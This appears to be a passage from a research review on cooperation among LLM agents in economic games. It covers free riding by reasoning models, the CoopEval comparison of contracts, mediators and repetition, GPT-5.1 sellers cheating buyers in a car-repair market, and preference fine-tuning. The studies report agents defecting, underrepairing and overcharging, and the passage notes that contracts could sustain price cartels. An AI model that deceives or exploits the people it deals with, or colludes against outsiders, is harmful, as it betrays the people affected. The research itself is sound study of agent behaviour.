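With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more: 9.3 tokens at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. If reasoning itself caused free riding, its contributions should have fallen. But its payoff fell from 43.7 to 37 tokens a round, less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment probably caused this loss, because contributions always add to the group's total and rewards only transfer tokens between agents.

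### The reply from incentives

On another view, reasoning models simply follow incentives. In a one-shot game, free riding earns more whatever the others do, so a model that defects may just have worked out the payoffs correctly. The two views make different predictions only when cooperation can pay:

| Situation | If reasoning weakens cooperation | If reasoning models follow incentives |
|---|---|---|
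| No return is possible | Reasoning models cooperate less than chat models | The same |
| Future returns outweigh the cost | They still cooperate less | They cooperate at least as much |
| An enforceable agreement rewards cooperation | They still cooperate less | They cooperate at least as much |

Li and Shirado also ran a ten-round version of their game. If each player starts a round with 1 unit, everyone earns 2 when all contribute, a lone free rider earns 2.5, and everyone earns 1 when nobody does. By the earlier formula, contribution can last if δ ≥ (2.5 − 2)/(2.5 − 1) = 1/3. Groups of four o1 agents still contributed only about 20 per cent of the time and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o agents.

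However, o1 was told only that future interactions were uncertain, so it could not tell whether contributing would benefit it. It also contributed more over time when grouped with GPT-4o, so its free riding was not fixed. GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these mixed groups.

The results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game are harder to explain by incentives. With all seven agents in one group, the same formula gives a threshold of about 0.56, and agents could see from their five-round history that play was repeated. Patient agents could have gained from contributing, yet o1-mini mostly didn't contribute. However, the program changed the agents' labels every round, so they couldn't single out a persistent free rider.

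Evidence from some later models favours the incentive view. In the gossip experiments, for example, DeepSeek's reasoning model never gave when its conduct was secret and always gave when recipients could report it.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models under several arrangements that reward cooperation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every prompt told the agent to maximise its own points.

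In one-shot games without any such arrangement, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Gemini without reasoning and Qwen were among them, so a model can free ride without reasoning at length. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. The instruction to maximise points may also have contributed, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal.

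The prisoner's dilemma shows how each arrangement works. In this version, each agent earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 3 and its partner earns 0.

Under repetition, the same two agents keep playing, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time (δ = 0.8). If defection brings permanent retaliation, neither agent gains by defecting when δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and 0.8 is well above that threshold.

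**Reputation.** Each agent meets a random partner each round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps the agent recognise a justified punishment.

A **mediator** is a program that plays for any agent that delegates its move. Suppose it cooperates when both agents delegate and defects when only one does. If your partner delegates, you earn 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, so you earn the same as if you had defected. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, even with a partner you don't trust.

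A contract attaches payments to moves and takes effect only if every player signs. If a defector has to pay its partner 2 points, for example, cooperating becomes the better move whatever your partner does. Against a cooperator, you earn 2 by cooperating and 3 − 2 = 1 by defecting. Against a defector, you earn 0 + 2 = 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, because the two payments cancel out.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which proposal to use. They also played a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma, and a version of the trust game in which both players choose at the same time. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player earns that number. Otherwise, the lower bidder earns the lower number plus 2, and the higher bidder earns the lower number minus 2.

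This table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates:

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
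| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Contracts did best overall, mainly because repetition worked poorly in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. Repetition scored highest in the trust game, where most models had difficulty writing a good contract. Their proposals made mutual cooperation stable only 50 to 67 per cent of the time.

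A contract can also leave a signer worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player earns when nobody contributes, while Qwen averaged 1.78. These averages varied widely between repetitions, so they may be weak evidence about Claude in general.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population of users who gradually switch to higher-scoring models. The average score rose to at least 0.99 under repetition, mediators and contracts, and fell to 0.02 without them. The models that earned the most for themselves therefore also cooperated well when cooperation was in their interest, as the incentive view predicts. In their written reasoning, agents most often justified their choices by citing their own payoff or strategic equilibrium, so their cooperation under repetition is best described as strategic reciprocity.

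Gemini's score under repetition was about the same with reasoning (0.63) as without it (0.65). So the claim that reasoning reduces cooperation fits several models from 2024 and early 2025 fairly well but doesn't hold for these newer ones.

### Why cooperation fell when partners changed

Reputation scored much lower than repetition, although in theory both can sustain full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that agents can more easily get away with free riding when partners keep changing, and that a few defectors can spoil cooperation for everyone. When the same two agents play repeatedly, retaliation stays between them, but under reputation, as under image scoring, an agent that punishes a defector damages its own record. Agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so one defection could easily lead to more.

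Agents scored lower with the fuller record, even though it showed which defections were justified. Lack of information therefore wasn't the main problem. Shorter histories also worked better than longer ones, much as Liu and colleagues found in repeated games.

The agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet, which removes the main reason to build a good reputation. Reputation worked much better in the gossip experiments, where copies of one model described each other's conduct in words, whereas here six different models had to interpret bare lists of moves.

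### Sellers who know more than buyers

CoopEval's contracts work because the program has access to every move and makes every payment. Many services are harder to check. A mechanic, for example, may know what is wrong with a car when the owner doesn't. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) studies this kind of market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on GPT-5.1.

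In terms of car repair, each buyer has a large or a small fault with equal probability, and only the seller can tell which. A full repair costs the seller 6 and fixes either fault, while a basic repair costs 2 and fixes only a small one. A working car is worth 10 to the buyer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. Sellers can cheat by doing too little, doing too much or charging for a full repair when they did a basic one. Erlei and Meub compared three remedies:

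- Liability requires the seller to fix the fault.
- Verifiability lets the buyer see which repair the seller did, so the seller has to charge the price for that repair.
- Reputation lets a buyer recognise individual sellers in later rounds, but not see how they treated others.

In theory, verifiability is enough to make sellers honest. A seller that charges 7 for a full repair and 3 for a basic one makes a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. Buyers should look for equal margins.

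GPT-5.1 buyers looked at prices instead. In one-shot markets with verifiability, sellers told to maximise their own payoff charged about 5 for the basic repair and 9 for the other, a margin of 3 on each, and no buyer came. Sellers without an assigned goal charged about 4 and 7, which made the basic repair more profitable, and every buyer came. If these sellers always did the basic repair, a buyer could expect only 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out.

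In one-shot markets with liability, all buyers took part and sellers fixed every fault, but sellers who were not assigned a concern for others still overcharged. Erlei and Meub did not test liability in the longer markets.

The longer markets ran for 16 rounds. The table shows how often sellers intended to do only a basic repair on a large fault. The number in brackets is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter.

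| Sellers | Neither remedy | Reputation | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73% (0.13) | 64% (0.14) | 53% (0.34) | 36% (0.46) |
| GPT-5.1, no assigned goal | 100% (0.47) | 87% (0.78) | 100% (0.09) | 99% (0.50) |
| Told to maximise own payoff | 100% (0.50) | 100% (0.19) | 97% (0.20) | 100% (0.35) |
| Told to care only about fairness | 2% (0.89) | 5% (0.85) | under 1% (0.75) | 2% (0.83) |
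| Told to maximise joint payoff | 6% (0.87) | 3% (0.85) | 3% (0.95) | 13% (0.84) |

Both remedies made people more honest, but they hardly changed how selfish GPT-5.1 sellers behaved. The buyers were partly responsible. A buyer who pays and still has the fault knows that the seller cheated, because a full repair always works. When reputation was available, buyers could have avoided that seller, but they kept returning to sellers with low prices. When the sellers were selfish, buyers paid 4.1 on average and could expect 0.9 a round from basic repairs, so they would have done better to stay out.

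A sentence in the prompt telling sellers to care about fairness or joint payoff had a much larger effect than either remedy. Sellers given this instruction seldom left a large fault unfixed. But those who maximised joint payoff lost money in the markets without verifiability, so no business could keep using them there. Sellers who cared about fairness roughly broke even without any remedy and made a profit in the other three markets.

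### Training a preference into a model

A prompt can be easy to change or ignore, so Lu and colleagues tried to train preferences into GPT-4o. They gave it 400 worked examples for each of two types. The rational type maximises its own expected payoff. The moral type weighs that payoff equally with what it would earn if its partner used the same strategy. All the examples came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first.

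Lu and colleagues tested the models on six versions of this game and compared them with people from an earlier experiment:

| Second mover cooperates | People | GPT-4o | Rational type | Moral type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| After defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |

The moral training made GPT-4o more responsive to payoffs. It didn't teach the model to return cooperation, which the original already did almost every time. In one of the six versions, a defector earned 90 and the other player 10, while mutual cooperation paid each player 45. If everyone cooperated as first mover and defected as second mover, each would average (90 + 10)/2 = 50, which is more than 45. The moral type returned cooperation only 32 per cent of the time in this version, but always did so in the other five.

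The rational training removed second-mover reciprocity completely. It also made this type always cooperate when it moved first, even where its stated beliefs made defection more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too many cases in which cooperating first was correct.

In the pricing market that Fish and colleagues designed, pairs of moral agents charged 1.64 with the profit prompt, compared with 1.73 for rational agents and 1.84 for the original GPT-4o. The competitive price was 1.47. Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with moral preferences, but a seller that asks what it would earn if its rival charged the same price should move towards the monopoly price, because the formula doesn't include customers. The training may have changed pricing in some other way, or the difference may be chance, since each result comes from only three runs.

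Describing the same preferences in a prompt didn't work for GPT-4o, which kept cooperating at high rates under both descriptions, but one sentence greatly changed how GPT-5.1 sellers behaved. Developers therefore have to test whether a particular model adopts an assigned preference.

### Where agreements can replace reciprocity

Enforceable agreements can replace reciprocity when a third party can check what each side did. Two agents can then cooperate without past dealings, the prospect of future ones or any goodwill. But such agreements could also enforce a price cartel, so an effective contract isn't always good for people outside it.

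Contracts become much weaker when cheating is hard to prove. Suppose the contract in the prisoner's dilemma makes a defector pay x points, but the program detects a defection only with probability v. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − vx on average, and cooperating earns 2, so the contract works only if

x ≥ 1/v.

A payment of 2 is enough if the program detects half of all defections, but if it detects only one in ten, the payment has to be 10, more than three times the most a player can earn in a round. Few owners would let an agent sign such a contract, especially if the program might also penalise honest agents by mistake. Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence by an expert is often impossible to prove, so liability in the repair market has the same weakness.

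Reciprocity can help when a partner sees poor quality but can't prove it to anyone else. A customer who is disappointed with a report can stop buying without defining a good report in advance. Among people, unenforceable bonuses worked for this reason, while strong incentives reduced effort beyond what the contract required. But GPT-5.1 buyers kept returning to sellers who had cheated them, so a designer can't assume that agents will reciprocate when a contract doesn't require it. A designer could easily test an explicit rule that buyers leave a seller after a failed repair.

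Neither approach works when the buyer never learns what happened. A car owner whose car runs again may not know that a cheaper repair would have been enough, and so would have no reason to punish the garage. The seller's honesty then depends on occasional audits or the seller's own preferences.
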